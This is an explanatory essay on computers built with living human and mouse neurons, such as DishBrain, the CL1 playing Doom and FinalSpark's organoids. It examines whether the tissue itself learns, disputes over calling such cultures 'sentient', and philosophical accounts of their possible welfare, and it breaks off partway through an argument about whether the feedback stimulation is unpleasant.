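# How neuroscientists and ethicists can jointly assess computers built with living neurons

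## Computers with living neurons: how they work and what they have done

A biological computing system is living neural tissue connected to electronics and software so that it processes signals or performs a task. Researchers also use the terms "synthetic biological intelligence" and, when the tissue is a small three-dimensional clump called an organoid, "organoid intelligence". University laboratories and at least two companies, Cortical Labs in Melbourne and FinalSpark in Switzerland, now run such systems, often with neurons grown from human stem cells.

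Before one of these laboratories trains human neurons on a task, an ethics committee, the company or the researchers must decide whether the laboratory owes anything to the cells themselves, beyond what it owes to the person who donated them. That decision depends on the kind of tissue, what the electronics do to it, and how much of the system's performance comes from the tissue. This last factor is harder to establish than it appears from the demonstrations.

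### From stem cells to tissue on an array

The human neurons begin as pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into any tissue of the body. Laboratories make these stem cells by reprogramming ordinary donor cells. Cortical Labs uses skin or blood cells for its commercial machine, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). DishBrain, the best-known experiment in the field, used cell lines derived from neonatal foreskin (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022).

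To turn stem cells into cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, researchers first block two signalling pathways, TGF-β and BMP, that would otherwise push them towards other fates, and the stem cells then become neural precursors. *Functional Neural Networks in Human Brain Organoids* describes a protocol for cortical organoids in which one pair of growth factors keeps the precursors dividing and a further set speeds their maturation. These organoids contain excitatory neurons, inhibitory neurons, supporting glial cells and two kinds of precursor. A quicker method uses a virus to switch on a single gene, NGN2, which turns a stem cell directly into a neuron, usually an excitatory one.

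The structure that cells form depends on how researchers grow them. Cells spread over a coated surface form a neural culture, a flat layer in which neurons extend fibres and connect more or less at random. Cells left to float and clump together organise themselves into a neural organoid, a ball of tissue at most a few millimetres wide that models part of the brain and has some of its layering and mix of cell types. Researchers can also fuse two or more organoids into an assembloid, in which cells from the different organoids connect, for example to study how neurons from one brain region form connections with those of another.

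An electrode array, a grid of tiny electrodes beneath the tissue, connects the neurons to the computer. When a neuron fires, the voltage near it changes briefly, and a nearby electrode records the change as a "spike". An electrode can also stimulate neurons by delivering a short pulse, which tends to make those close by fire. The pulse is usually positive and then negative, so that the charges cancel and don't damage the tissue or the electrode. Arrays vary widely in resolution. The one in DishBrain had about 26,000 electrodes and could record from 1,024 of them at once. Cortical Labs' commercial machine has 59, and each FinalSpark organoid rests on eight. With eight electrodes, each channel picks up a small group of neurons, and most of the organoid's interior goes unobserved.

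### One cycle of a closed loop

In a closed loop, the tissue's activity changes an environment, and the change returns to the tissue as stimulation. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* traces the idea to work before DishBrain: Steve Potter's "animat", a simulated animal that a culture's activity steered while the simulation fed stimulation back, and Thomas DeMarse's cultures connected to a flight simulator. DishBrain's environment was a simplified version of *Pong*, the arcade game in which a paddle must intercept a moving ball.

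1. The software looked up where the ball was relative to the paddle and chose one of eight stimulating electrodes to match. It sent pulses of 75 millivolts there, at 4 per second when the ball was at the far wall, rising to 40 per second as it neared the paddle. Position therefore determined the place of the pulses, and distance determined their rate.
2. Neurons near that electrode fired, and activity spread through the culture.
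3. The array sampled the voltages 20,000 times a second. The software picked out spikes and ignored all readings at the moments when it was itself stimulating.
4. Every 10 milliseconds the software compared the spikes in two sets of electrodes that the team had designated in advance as "motor regions". More activity in one moved the paddle up, more in the other moved it down.
5. The software moved the ball and returned to the first step, unless the paddle had just met or missed the ball, in which case the culture received feedback.

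The loop took about 5 milliseconds to go from a spike to new stimulation. The culture received pulses at eight places rather than a picture of the game, and the software converted the difference between two spike counts into movement.

### The DishBrain experiment

The experiment's central idea was the feedback the culture received after each hit or miss. After a hit, all eight electrodes fired together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, always in the same way. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, at 150 millivolts, followed by a pause and a new ball on a random course. (Whether such stimulation could be unpleasant is a separate question from whether it works.) Kagan and colleagues based the design on the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of the study. It holds that self-organising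 systems act to keep their input predictable. If the theory applied to a dish of neurons, the culture's activity should shift towards patterns that avoided the random stimulation by hitting the ball more often.

The team plated about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, or about a million human cells, onto each array. They measured average rally length, the number of hits before a miss, and mainly compared the first five minutes of each twenty-minute session with the remaining fifteen. They ran 101 sessions with mouse cells, 138 with human cells, and 160 control sessions. The controls used arrays with culture medium and no cells, live cultures that moved the paddle but received no stimulation, or a simulation in which random noise drove the paddle.

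Rally length rose over the session with both mouse and human neurons but in none of the controls, which included human kidney-derived cells that are not electrically active. Human cultures started worse than the empty arrays but finished better than every control group and slightly ahead of the mouse cells. Kagan and colleagues report the gain as a test statistic (t = 6.15 for mouse cells, 10.44 for human cells), which measures how clearly the change stands out from the variation, not the number of extra hits. The absolute level of play was low; their analysis defines a "long rally" as more than three hits in a row.

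The results on the secondary measures are less consistent. Both kinds of culture had fewer "aces" (balls missed without any hit) over time, but in the later period the mouse cultures did not have fewer than the empty arrays. The human cultures had more long rallies than the noise simulation but not more than the empty arrays or the unstimulated cultures. The 239 sessions with stimulated neurons also came from only 20 cultures. Very small p-values such as the one reported for human cells (around 10⁻¹⁹) can only arise if each session is counted as an independent observation, but sessions from the same dish are not independent. This problem weakens the claimed certainty of the effect more than the evidence for its direction.

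A follow-up experiment tested what the feedback contributed. One set of cultures received the standard hit and miss signals. A second set received silence and a restart after a miss, and no special signal after a hit. For the rest, the ball bounced on after a miss, so they received its position throughout but no feedback on their actions. Only the standard feedback produced a significant improvement over the session. Silence after a miss still gave longer rallies than no feedback, which fits the idea that an interruption followed by an unpredictable restart is itself a weak signal.

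The paper also raises a simpler explanation. Rapid firing strengthens synapses, so the burst after a hit may have stabilised whatever connections had just been active, while random pulses after a miss may have disrupted them. Under this explanation, the neurons don't predict anything. The NESS (2022), a sceptics' site, described the experiment in much the same way, as reinforcement of random firing that happened to go in the right direction, with *Pong* as a metaphor. It objected even more strongly to the word "sentience" in the paper's title, though that dispute is more about meaning than data. Kagan and colleagues call their evidence for the free energy account supportive but not conclusive.

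The team did not find robust learning from one day to the next, and the cultures appeared to start over each session.

### The CL1, Doom and the newest organoid results

Cortical Labs has since turned the approach into a product. The CL1 combines human neurons, an electrode array and a life-support system in one box and costs $35,000. TechSpot reports that the first run was 115 units and that the cells work for up to six months. In February 2026 the company released a video of a CL1 connected to *Doom*, the 1993 shooting game, using what it says are around 200,000 neurons. According to Tom's Hardware's *‘200,000 living human neurons’ on a microchip demonstrated playing Doom*, software by the independent researcher Sean Cole converts the game's video feed into patterns of stimulation, and particular firing patterns make the player's character move or shoot. Brett Kagan, first author of the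 DishBrain paper, said in the video that the cells were learning but were "absolutely not" champions.

Unlike DishBrain, this system had two parts that could learn, because Cole paired the neurons with a standard learning algorithm. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the hybrid did better than the algorithm alone.

FinalSpark offers remote access instead of a machine. Its Neuroplatform keeps organoids about half a millimetre across on electrode arrays in its laboratory, four to an array, and outside researchers stimulate and record them through a programming interface. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2026), by a Bristol group, is the most informative study on the platform so far. The group slid an artificial fingertip across each of the 26 Braille letters ten times at each of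 five pressing depths, making 1,300 recordings. They divided the sensor into eight regions, one per electrode, and used the readings from each region to set the number, length, strength and timing of the pulses. They then used a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to predict the letter from the number of spikes on each channel over the following half-second.

With single organoids, the classifier was right 57% to 67% of the time, or about 61% on average, compared with under 4% for guessing. Combining the responses of three organoids raised accuracy to 83%. The organoids received no feedback in this open-loop task, and nobody tried to train them.

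Researchers have also applied closed-loop training to three-dimensional tissue. In February, AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026) reported that researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had trained brain organoids on the cart-pole problem, a long-standing test of control systems in which a cart must keep moving to balance an upright pole. The peer-reviewed study, *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids* by Robbins and colleagues, appeared in *Cell Reports* this year. A review, *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair*, treats the study as evidence that closed-loop training of organoids is feasible in the dish.

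### How much of the learning is the tissue's?

Each of these systems has an encoder, which turns the task into stimulation, and a decoder, which turns spikes into an answer or a move. Either can account for much of the system's performance. If the stimulation already contains the solution, the tissue only has to pass it on. If the decoder has adjustable weights, training can improve the decoder without changing the tissue. This matters for the ethical question because people will cite performance as evidence about the tissue, which it is only to the extent that the tissue produced it.

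In the Braille study, Liu and colleagues also tested the classifier without an organoid. It identified 82% of the letters when given the stimulation pattern directly, compared with 83% with three organoids and 61% with one. An earlier version, *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2025), reported the same 61% and 83% without this comparison, so a reader could easily have credited the tissue with recognising letters.

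A general result from information theory explains why the baseline is so high. Let L be the letter, S the stimulation and R the organoid's response. If the letter affects the response only through the stimulation, then I(L;R) ≤ I(L;S), where I is the amount of information one variable carries about another. The organoid therefore cannot add information about the letter, but it can rearrange the information so that a simple classifier can extract it more easily. Reservoir computing relies on this, using the tissue as a fixed but complicated filter while training changes only the readout.

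Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids contribute robustness. When they corrupted half the channels, the three-organoid system kept between 68% and 83% accuracy, depending on the kind of corruption, compared with 55% to 67% for direct decoding. But the comparison is not quite even, because the organoid system had three separate responses to each letter, while direct decoding had one copy of the stimulus. Redundancy alone could account for some of the advantage.

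The electrodes might also record the stimulation itself and count it as spikes. The published Braille analysis discards the first 10 milliseconds after each stimulus for this reason. But the pulses come in trains of four to ten, spaced 10 milliseconds apart, so most of them fall after the discarded window. Unless the platform suppresses the later artefacts in some other way, part of the recorded response might be the stimulation itself. During the DishBrain pilots, Kagan's team discovered that their method for keeping stimulation out of the readout was failing, and they had to replace it before the main study.

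The decoder problem is most acute in *Doom*, and Cole raised it himself. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he warned in his code's documentation that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that the software may learn to play by itself and bypass the cells. He therefore built in ablations, switches that replace the neurons' spikes with random ones or with none. According to the project's documentation on Mintlify, the video used a purely linear readout, both ablations led to no learning at all, and the CL1 was therefore doing the learning.

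The last step does not follow. A linear readout without a constant term computes the score of each action as a = Ws, where s is the list of spike counts and W the weights. With no spikes, every score is zero whatever the weights. With random spikes, the scores are unrelated to what is happening in the game. In both cases, the setup makes learning to play all but impossible. The ablations therefore show that the decoder depends on the spikes, but they cannot show that the neurons changed, because a decoder with trainable weights could learn just as well from tissue that always responded to each stimulus in the same way. The documentation's answer is that the cells are not static and respond differently as training goes on. That is surely true of living neurons, but their responses could also change because of drift or fatigue rather than learning.

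An outside check had the same limit. In *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, Buntz (2026) ran the public code without living cells, using software to supply the signal. With that signal intact, 27% of the episodes in the main set passed a modest score threshold, compared with 7% with random input and 8% with none. Results varied widely with the random starting conditions, and the character never killed anything. Buntz concluded that the decoder responds to its input and that only a live dish with the same controls could show whether neurons learn. One could also argue that if software without neurons can improve when fed a structured signal, improvement in the hybrid is weak evidence that its neurons are learning.

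Improvement within a session is harder to attribute to software in DishBrain, even though it is the older and simpler experiment. Its decoder had no trained weights, only a correction that evened out activity between the motor regions. An adaptive algorithm helped choose the layout of those regions in a pilot study, after which the team fixed it. However, the experiment lacked a control in which cultures received the same feedback without having caused it. One could record the feedback from one culture's game and replay it to another. If the second culture's activity changed in the same way, the stimulation alone would explain the effect, but if only the first improved, the link between action and consequence must have mattered. The no-feedback condition does not settle this, because those cultures received less stimulation as well as no consequences. Kagan and colleagues list stimulation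 decoupled from the environment as a next step.

To show convincingly that the tissue in a system with a trained decoder is learning, researchers would need at least two more tests. In the first, they would freeze the decoder partway through training and check whether performance still improved, since any further gain would have to come from the cells. In the second, they would repeat the training with a drug that blocks changes in synaptic strength. The drug should eliminate the gain if the tissue was learning, but leave it largely intact if the tissue was only relaying signals.

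### Physical limits

None of this tissue has blood vessels, so oxygen and nutrients have to diffuse in from the surrounding fluid. Diffusion works over a few hundred micrometres, so the centre of a larger organoid tends to starve and die. This is the main reason organoids stay small. A FinalSpark organoid has a volume of less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre. Flat cultures avoid this problem but lack three-dimensional structure, and Kagan and colleagues describe the wiring in theirs as very simple even compared with that of small animals.

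A culture of a million cells has about as many cells as a honeybee has neurons, though not every cell plated in a dish is a neuron or survives. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons. Unlike the neurons in a dish, the bee's form specialised circuits attached to a body.

The cells are also young. Mouse neurons in the DishBrain work fired in synchronised bursts after about two weeks, while human neurons from the slower protocol took more than ten weeks. Even after months of growth, human organoids broadly resemble fetal rather than adult brain tissue. Liu and colleagues describe neurons in their organoids as mature, but this refers to individual cells and does not imply an adult circuit.

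The living tissue in these computers also doesn't last long compared with a brain. FinalSpark's organoids stay electrically active for up to about 100 days in good conditions, and the claimed lifespan for the CL1 is up to six months. The DishBrain cultures did not tolerate more than an hour and a half of testing in a single session, probably because the running equipment warmed the wells and the fluid evaporated.

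## What "sentience" means when it is said of cultured neurons

The title of the DishBrain paper says that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience". In their introduction, Kagan and colleagues propose that the cultures would meet a "formal definition" of sentience, taken from earlier work by Friston, as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. This is a much weaker claim than that the cultures can feel, which is how most philosophers and animal-welfare scientists would understand the title.

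They also say that to behave sentiently, a system must learn how the outside world affects its internal states and how those states, through action, affect the world. It must also infer from its sensory input when to adopt a particular activity and what that activity will change. Neither requirement includes experience, so a system could meet both without feeling anything.

Ethicists usually use "sentience" to mean a capacity for feeling, including states such as pleasure and pain. According to *Neural organoids*, a British report published by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in May 2026, this is broadly how experts in animal ethics and the philosophy of mind use the word. Someone who learns that a dish of neurons is sentient in this sense has a reason to worry about what the laboratory does to it, which learning only that the dish is responsive doesn't yet provide.

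### Experience, feeling and intelligence

A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made the phrase famous in 1974 with the example of a bat, which presumably has experiences, though humans can't know what it is like to navigate by echo. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. At least in principle, a machine could have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* (2023) takes its title from Nagel's phrase and covers DishBrain as well as organoids.

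Sentience, as ethicists generally use the word, is the capacity to have feelings such as pain or pleasure. It is narrower than phenomenal consciousness, because a creature that saw colours but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious without being sentient. Some writers, however, apply "sentience" to any experience at all. The neuroscientist Anil Seth avoids the word because its usage varies. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he cites the DishBrain paper as an example of its use for mere responsiveness.

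Intelligence concerns what a system can do. *Intelligence across humans and machines* (2023) proposes defining it as an agent's ability to process internal and external information to adapt to its environment, but concedes that neither psychologists nor computer scientists agree on a definition. For Kagan and colleagues, intelligence is goal-directed behaviour, which they infer from learning in the game. Their definitions of intelligence and sentience are therefore nearly the same. A culture that adapts its firing to the consequences meets both, so it is hard to see what "sentient" adds. On the ethicists' definition of sentience, a system can have either one without the other. A chess program presumably feels nothing, however well it plays, and a newborn baby can suffer before it is able to play any game.

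### Four test cases

| Case | Responds through adaptive internal processes | Has experiences at that moment | Has the capacity to feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | No | No, on most views | No, on most views |
| Person in dreamless sleep | Hardly | Probably not | Yes |
| Blindsight patient facing an object he reports not seeing | Yes | Yes, but he reports none of the object | Yes |
| Culture that improves at *Pong* | Yes, if the improvement is learning | The game can't show it | The game can't show it |

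An ordinary thermostat reacts to temperature but doesn't learn, so it fails the DishBrain definition. A thermostat that learned how fast the house warms up and switched the heating on early would come much closer to meeting it. Kagan and colleagues might well accept that, but nobody would conclude that the owner had moral obligations to the thermostat.

Sleep shows that experience can also occur with little responsiveness. *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023), an ethical analysis of DishBrain, uses a standard distinction between creature consciousness, roughly being awake, and state consciousness, which is what it is like to have a particular experience. A dreamer isn't awake and barely reacts to the room, yet may have vivid experiences. In dreamless sleep the experiences probably stop too, but the sleeper is still sentient, because sentience is a capacity that a person keeps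 while asleep. For the same reason, a period when the electrodes record little activity would not by itself rule out sentience in a culture.

Damage to the primary visual cortex can cause blindsight. Patients report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but when experimenters press them to guess, they can point to objects there or distinguish orientations well above chance. Kagan and his co-authors cited such studies in a 2022 commentary to separate sentience from consciousness. Milford and colleagues call using the studies this way shrewd.

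The case does show that a brain can use a stimulus to guide action when the person reports no experience of it, so good performance doesn't establish experience. But blindsight gives no reason to think that cultured neurons lack experience. Researchers know about the gap in the patient's vision only because he can tell them that he sees nothing there and describe what he sees elsewhere, and a culture can't report anything. Some philosophers also doubt the standard reading of blindsight and suggest that patients have faint visual experiences they hesitate to report.

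The *Pong* culture can't give such reports, and longer rallies are no substitute for them. Milford and colleagues accept that DishBrain itself may not be phenomenally conscious, though they think refined versions of it very possibly could be.

### The 2023 exchange in *Neuron*

In March 2023, the journal that had published the DishBrain paper printed a letter titled *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which objected to both "intelligence" and "sentience". Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter, and 28 others commented on it and signed. Most of the 30 work in neuroscience, so the dispute was largely among neuroscientists. The ethicists Milford, Shaw and Starke, by contrast, were willing to use the minimal definition.

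The DishBrain team answered in the same issue. From their reply, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, and from a brief summary by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, one can set out the objection as others have reported it:

1. Scientific evidence doesn't support the terms "sentience" and "intelligence" for these cultures.
2. By using them anyway, the authors oversold their results and created media buzz and controversy.
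3. Scientists should communicate accurately, which includes crediting earlier work, and the paper's introduction left out relevant studies.
4. Misleading language lets misunderstandings fuel the ethical debate.
5. The definitions of intelligent behaviour and sentience therefore matter, and researchers can't treat them as a side issue.

Kagan and colleagues accept the conclusion and much of the third and fourth points. They acknowledge that they left out the studies for lack of space, and agree that misunderstandings shouldn't drive ethical debates. On overselling, they say they claimed no treatments or cures, briefed experienced science reporters and presented complex applications as future work. They had added the explicit definition of sentience in response to comments on a preprint, which had been public since 2021.

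Their main defence, on the first point, is that they meant "sentience" to be deflationary, in line with the literature on the free energy principle, where everyday psychological words have technical meanings. "Surprise", for example, means self-information, or −log₂ p for an event of probability p, and doesn't require anyone to be startled. If each of eight electrodes is equally likely to deliver the next pulse, the pulse's location carries −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits of surprise, falling to zero if the location is certain. They add that previous work had found at least 71 definitions of intelligence, many of which fit their usage.

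This is a reasonable defence of the paper's text, but less so of its title. The authors propose in the text that cultures "would meet" a definition of sentience, which they then give, but the title states without qualification that the cultures exhibit sentience, and many people will see only the title. The technical usage is also closer to the question of experience than the word "deflationary" suggests, since the first work the authors cite for it is titled *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*.

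The comparison with "surprise" is also weak because lawmakers had already attached duties to "sentience", but not to "surprise". Britain has an Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act, and a review of the evidence for feeling helped to win legal protection for octopuses and crabs. Scientists can give an ordinary word a technical meaning, but "sentience" already had one in another field.

### What evidence could settle

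No experiment can decide whether responsiveness should be called "sentience", because the two sides could agree about every spike in the data and still disagree about the word. When the paper came out, one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the work "super cool" and accepted that the neurons changed their responses, but described these as simple circuit responses, not "SciFi style intelligence in a dish".

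The claim that the cultures meet even the modest DishBrain definition of sentience, however, could turn out to be false. That definition requires a system to learn what its own actions do. Without a control that used replayed feedback, the experiment can't rule out that the neurons merely reacted to stimulation, in which case they would not meet the definition.

Whether the cultures feel anything is also a question of fact. But the *Pong* experiment wasn't designed to collect the kind of evidence needed to answer it, and the DishBrain definition of "sentience" doesn't require such evidence.

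Researchers can also test whether the word "sentience" misleads people. Kagan and colleagues report a sentiment analysis in which fewer than 9% of responses to their work were negative. That figure measures approval, so a reader who is excited because they think the cultures have feelings counts as positive. A better study would show some readers the title alone and others the title with the definition, then ask both groups whether the cultures can feel pain. If the definition made little difference to their answers, the critics' worry about communication would hold up even if the paper used the word consistently.

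### Attempts to settle the vocabulary

In their reply, Kagan and colleagues recommended glossaries in the short term, followed by a standard nomenclature. A year later, in *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*, a larger group (Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues, 2024) invited scientists, philosophers and others to agree on terms for both living and silicon systems. They were now less in favor of glossaries, because they thought a separate one for every paper would burden readers, especially non-experts.

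They suggest that authors flag each term as "empirical", for things one can measure, or "nominally qualitative", for subjective perspectives. Learning would normally be empirical, because observers can track changes in behaviour. Phenomenal consciousness would normally be nominally qualitative, because no robust measure of it exists. Words with both uses, such as "sentience", would need a flag each time they are used.

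The group proposes a modified Delphi method for agreeing on the definitions. Experts answer fairly open questions anonymously, the organisers sort and summarise the answers, and the experts revise their views over further rounds. A language model would survey existing definitions to provide a starting point. If the experts still can't agree on a term, a weighted majority vote would decide its definition.

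The flags would help even without agreed definitions, because marking "sentience" as empirical would warn readers not to infer feeling. A vote is less promising because, although it could standardise usage among the people who took part, it would not change what the word means in animal-welfare law or to a newspaper reader. The group also asks volunteers to register through Cortical Labs' website, which may put off the company's critics, whose agreement would matter most. The group does not appear to have produced a finished guide yet, and *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*, a 2025 review, still describes "a babel of terms" for combinations of living things and machines.

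The Nuffield Council's report defines sentience as the capacity to experience feelings "such as pain, pleasure, sadness or joy". It takes this definition from animal-welfare science, while acknowledging that people don't agree on how to define the word. The Council calls for consensus on the thresholds or "hallmarks" by which one could recognise sentience in a neural model. It also supports a 2022 agreement on names for the tissues and wants scientists to keep discussing terminology.

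To agree on the hallmarks of sentience, researchers need some agreement on what sentience is. If it means responsiveness, adaptive behaviour in a closed loop is enough to establish it. If it means the capacity to feel, a closed loop is at most a reason to investigate further. The Nuffield Council lists being connected to a computer that allows interaction with an environment among the factors that may make sentience more likely. Its report also describes a broad scientific consensus that today's organoids are not capable of even rudimentary sentience. That consensus is compatible with everything Kagan and colleagues reported about *Pong*, although the two appear to conflict.

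### One sentence in three documents

Take the sentence "these neural cultures are sentient" and put it in a press report, a consent form and an application for ethics review.

*The disembodied brain cells playing video games* (Barnes, 2026), an article in *The Spectator*, correctly quotes the DishBrain definition, including the words about responsiveness. It then tells readers that the researchers acknowledge having made something "in some sense, aware", which doesn't follow from the definition. Barnes drew this conclusion even though he had quoted the definition, which suggests that glossaries alone won't prevent the misunderstanding.

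The Nuffield Council reports that the UK has no standard consent form for neural organoid research and that biobanks tend to seek generic consent without naming particular projects, so the example here has to be hypothetical. Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues, in *The Technology, Opportunities and Challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, want donors to be well informed and able to negotiate compensation. Suppose a form told donors that their cells might become "sentient neural cultures". One donor might take this to mean that the cells will react to electrical pulses, while another might think she was agreeing to let her tissue be used to create something that could suffer. Her worry could be personal as well as moral, since some participants in an American study saw organoids as an extension of the donor.

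A promise that the cultures will *not* be sentient would be no clearer, because it could be false by the DishBrain definition. The form could leave out the word "sentient" and explain that the cells will respond to stimulation and may change with training. It could add that nobody has shown that such cultures feel anything, and that scientists have no agreed test for whether they do.

An ethics committee faces the same ambiguity. Milford and colleagues found the DishBrain paper's ethics statement surprisingly short. It cites Australia's national statement on research with humans and its code on animals in science, and notes that the institutions had approved the work. A committee can reasonably concentrate on the cell donors and the mice if "sentient" means responsive, but if it means capable of feeling, the committee must also consider what four seconds of random stimulation after every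 missed ball might be like for the culture. The Nuffield Council suggests that signs of possible sentience in a model could prompt mandatory extra review, so the choice of meaning could determine whether an experiment gets that review. To avoid deciding this by accident, a committee can ask applicants to replace "sentient" with a description of what they have observed.

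## What could be good or bad for cultured neural tissue

Four seconds of random stimulation can be bad for a neural culture only if the culture has welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for it, for its own sake. This requires a being for whom some states are better or worse, regardless of how they affect its functioning or the experiment. Laboratory staff say that fresh medium is good for cells and that heat is bad for them, but this is the same sense in which rust is bad for a car, and it creates no obligation to the car.

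In a closed loop, it is unclear whether things could be good or bad for the culture alone or for the culture together with its software. If the *Doom* hybrid has a goal of surviving in the game, that goal may belong to the whole system or only to the decoder. Any feelings would more plausibly belong to the tissue.

### Three accounts of welfare

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse. On their view, a culture has a welfare only if it has feelings, and its learning or lifespan matters only if it affects those feelings. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects hedonism in *Sentience and Moral Status*, using an argument Robert Nozick made famous in 1974 that two people with identical experiences can differ in welfare if one is deceived. This objection applies only to the claim that feelings are all that matter, so a culture that felt pain would still be badly off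 on almost any account of welfare.

On the second account, a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it desires. It is hard to say what a DishBrain culture could have desired. The experimenters described it as hitting a ball, but the tissue received pulses at eight places, so at most it could have wanted predictable pulses. Psychologists test whether a rat presses a lever because it wants the food by making the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. A rat that then presses less was pressing for the food, while one that carries on as before was pressing out of habit. There is no obvious way to make a burst of pulses unattractive to a culture. The cultures also seemed to start over each session, so any desire would have had to form again each time.

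The third account lists things that are good for a being whether or not it enjoys or wants them, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. In *Beyond consciousness* (2025), Kataoka, Niikawa and colleagues consider the suggestion that DishBrain might have some of these goods because it "knows" where the ball is and "achieves" a hit. They answer that these differ so much in kind from human knowledge and achievement that they are unlikely to have the same value. This seems right, but they don't say what makes an achievement valuable. One natural answer is that it has to matter to the achiever, which would make its value depend on the achiever's feelings or desires.

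### Why most authors require feeling

In 1789 Jeremy Bentham wrote that the question to ask about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. Peter Singer argued in 1975 that a being that cannot suffer or enjoy things has no interests. Most writers since then have tied moral status to sentience for much the same reason. We can owe something to a being for its own sake only if we can make its life better or worse, and it is hard to see how we could do that to a being that is indifferent to everything.

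The philosopher Declan Smithies illustrates the point with an imaginary blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. He concludes that the blob is conscious but has no moral status. Joshua Shepherd considers a similar case in *The moral status of conscious subjects*. He leans toward the view that a world whose only inhabitant experiences a slight brightness is no more valuable than one whose only inhabitant experiences nothing.

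Chalmers disagrees. He imagines "philosophical Vulcans", who perceive, think and act consciously but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. They still pursue projects, such as advancing science, because they judge them important. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive, and that a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's. He also imagines humans with a very narrow emotional range. If their lives matter fully, it would be odd if a Vulcan's life didn't matter at all, since Vulcans feel only slightly less. If their lives matter less, so do the lives of actual people with muted feelings.

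Chalmers draws on neuroscience to answer the objection that Vulcans couldn't really desire anything, because desire involves pleasure at the prospect of getting what one wants. Researchers distinguish "wanting", the system that motivates an animal to pursue something, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it, and argue that either can occur without the other. This makes desire without feeling more believable, but it doesn't show that such a desire would matter morally. For that, Chalmers relies on his intuition about the Vulcans.

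A more radical minority view drops the requirement of consciousness as well. As Kataoka and colleagues report it, Shepherd argued in 2023 that a biological computing system would have some moral status if it engaged in activities that contribute to its own welfare, which he understood broadly to include satisfying needs and developing capacities. Others would then have a duty, though not an absolute one, not to obstruct those activities. Kataoka and colleagues reply that a system could be an agent in this sense without its agency mattering morally. A few authors base moral concern instead on the tissue's human origin or the symbolic value people attach to brains. Those considerations might give a laboratory duties concerning a culture, but they wouldn't make anything good or bad for the culture.

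A dish of neurons is more like the blob than the Vulcans, who reason and choose careers. If a culture has any experience, it may be minimal and neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and even Chalmers is only "somewhat inclined" to grant a being like that partial moral status. Kataoka and colleagues note that ethicists writing about organoids have rarely discussed such rudimentary consciousness, although it is the kind organoids could most easily have.

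### Valence and the range of feeling

The blob lacks valence, the felt goodness or badness of an experience. Shepherd's examples include the painfulness of pain, the unease of food poisoning, the gnawing of boredom and the warmth of thinking about a first love. Valence is a feature of the experience, so it differs from a judgement. Someone can judge that a tax is bad without feeling anything unpleasant.

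In their 2023 survey, Kagan and colleagues cite Shepherd's view, from *Consciousness and Moral Status* (2018), that moral status depends mainly on "evaluative sophistication" rather than intelligence. They explain this as a capacity for a wide range of valenced experiences, and infer that a biological computing system could reach human-like intelligence without thereby having moral status. Shepherd's view goes back to Bentham's question about suffering. He was objecting to the assumption that beings much cleverer than humans would automatically matter more. He argued that a machine could be highly intelligent in one domain and have almost no evaluative life. Even if it were conscious, its experiences might then have about as much value as those of a very simple animal. A machine built to design buildings, by contrast, might evaluate materials and sites in sophisticated ways, and its experiences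 could then have a great deal of value.

Shepherd's version is more detailed than the summary. He first describes a being's "evaluative space" by its size and internal coherence. In the later chapter he uses three measures: how many kinds of experiential property the being can have, how many it can combine in one experience, and how well its experiences make sense together over time. Grief at a funeral, for example, draws on memory, language and love as well as sadness, and Shepherd thinks all of them contribute to how much the experience matters.

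If cultured neurons had any experience with valence, that would be enough, on Shepherd's account, for their mental life to have some value. The richness of their evaluative space affects *how much* value there can be, and he uses richness mainly to compare beings when someone has to choose between them. A culture whose only feeling was unpleasant would have almost no range of feeling, but it would still have a welfare, and a very poor one. Shepherd also concedes in a note that a being with a simple evaluative space might conceivably have very intense highs and lows. The simplicity of today's cultures is therefore a reason to expect little variety of feeling, if they feel anything, but it is weaker evidence of how bad a feeling could be.

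Intelligence is still relevant on this view. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the more sophisticated neural architecture needed for human-like intelligence may also allow more complex and morally more valuable experiences.

### Is the signal after a miss unpleasant?

DishBrain is the hardest example because the experimenters delivered the random stimulation as a consequence of failure, and the cultures then failed less often. A simple argument concludes that the stimulation was unpleasant:

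1. The culture changes its firing in a way that avoids the random stimulation.
2. If a system learns to avoid a stimulus, the stimulus is aversive to it.
3. If a stimulus is aversive to a system, the system feels it as unpleasant.

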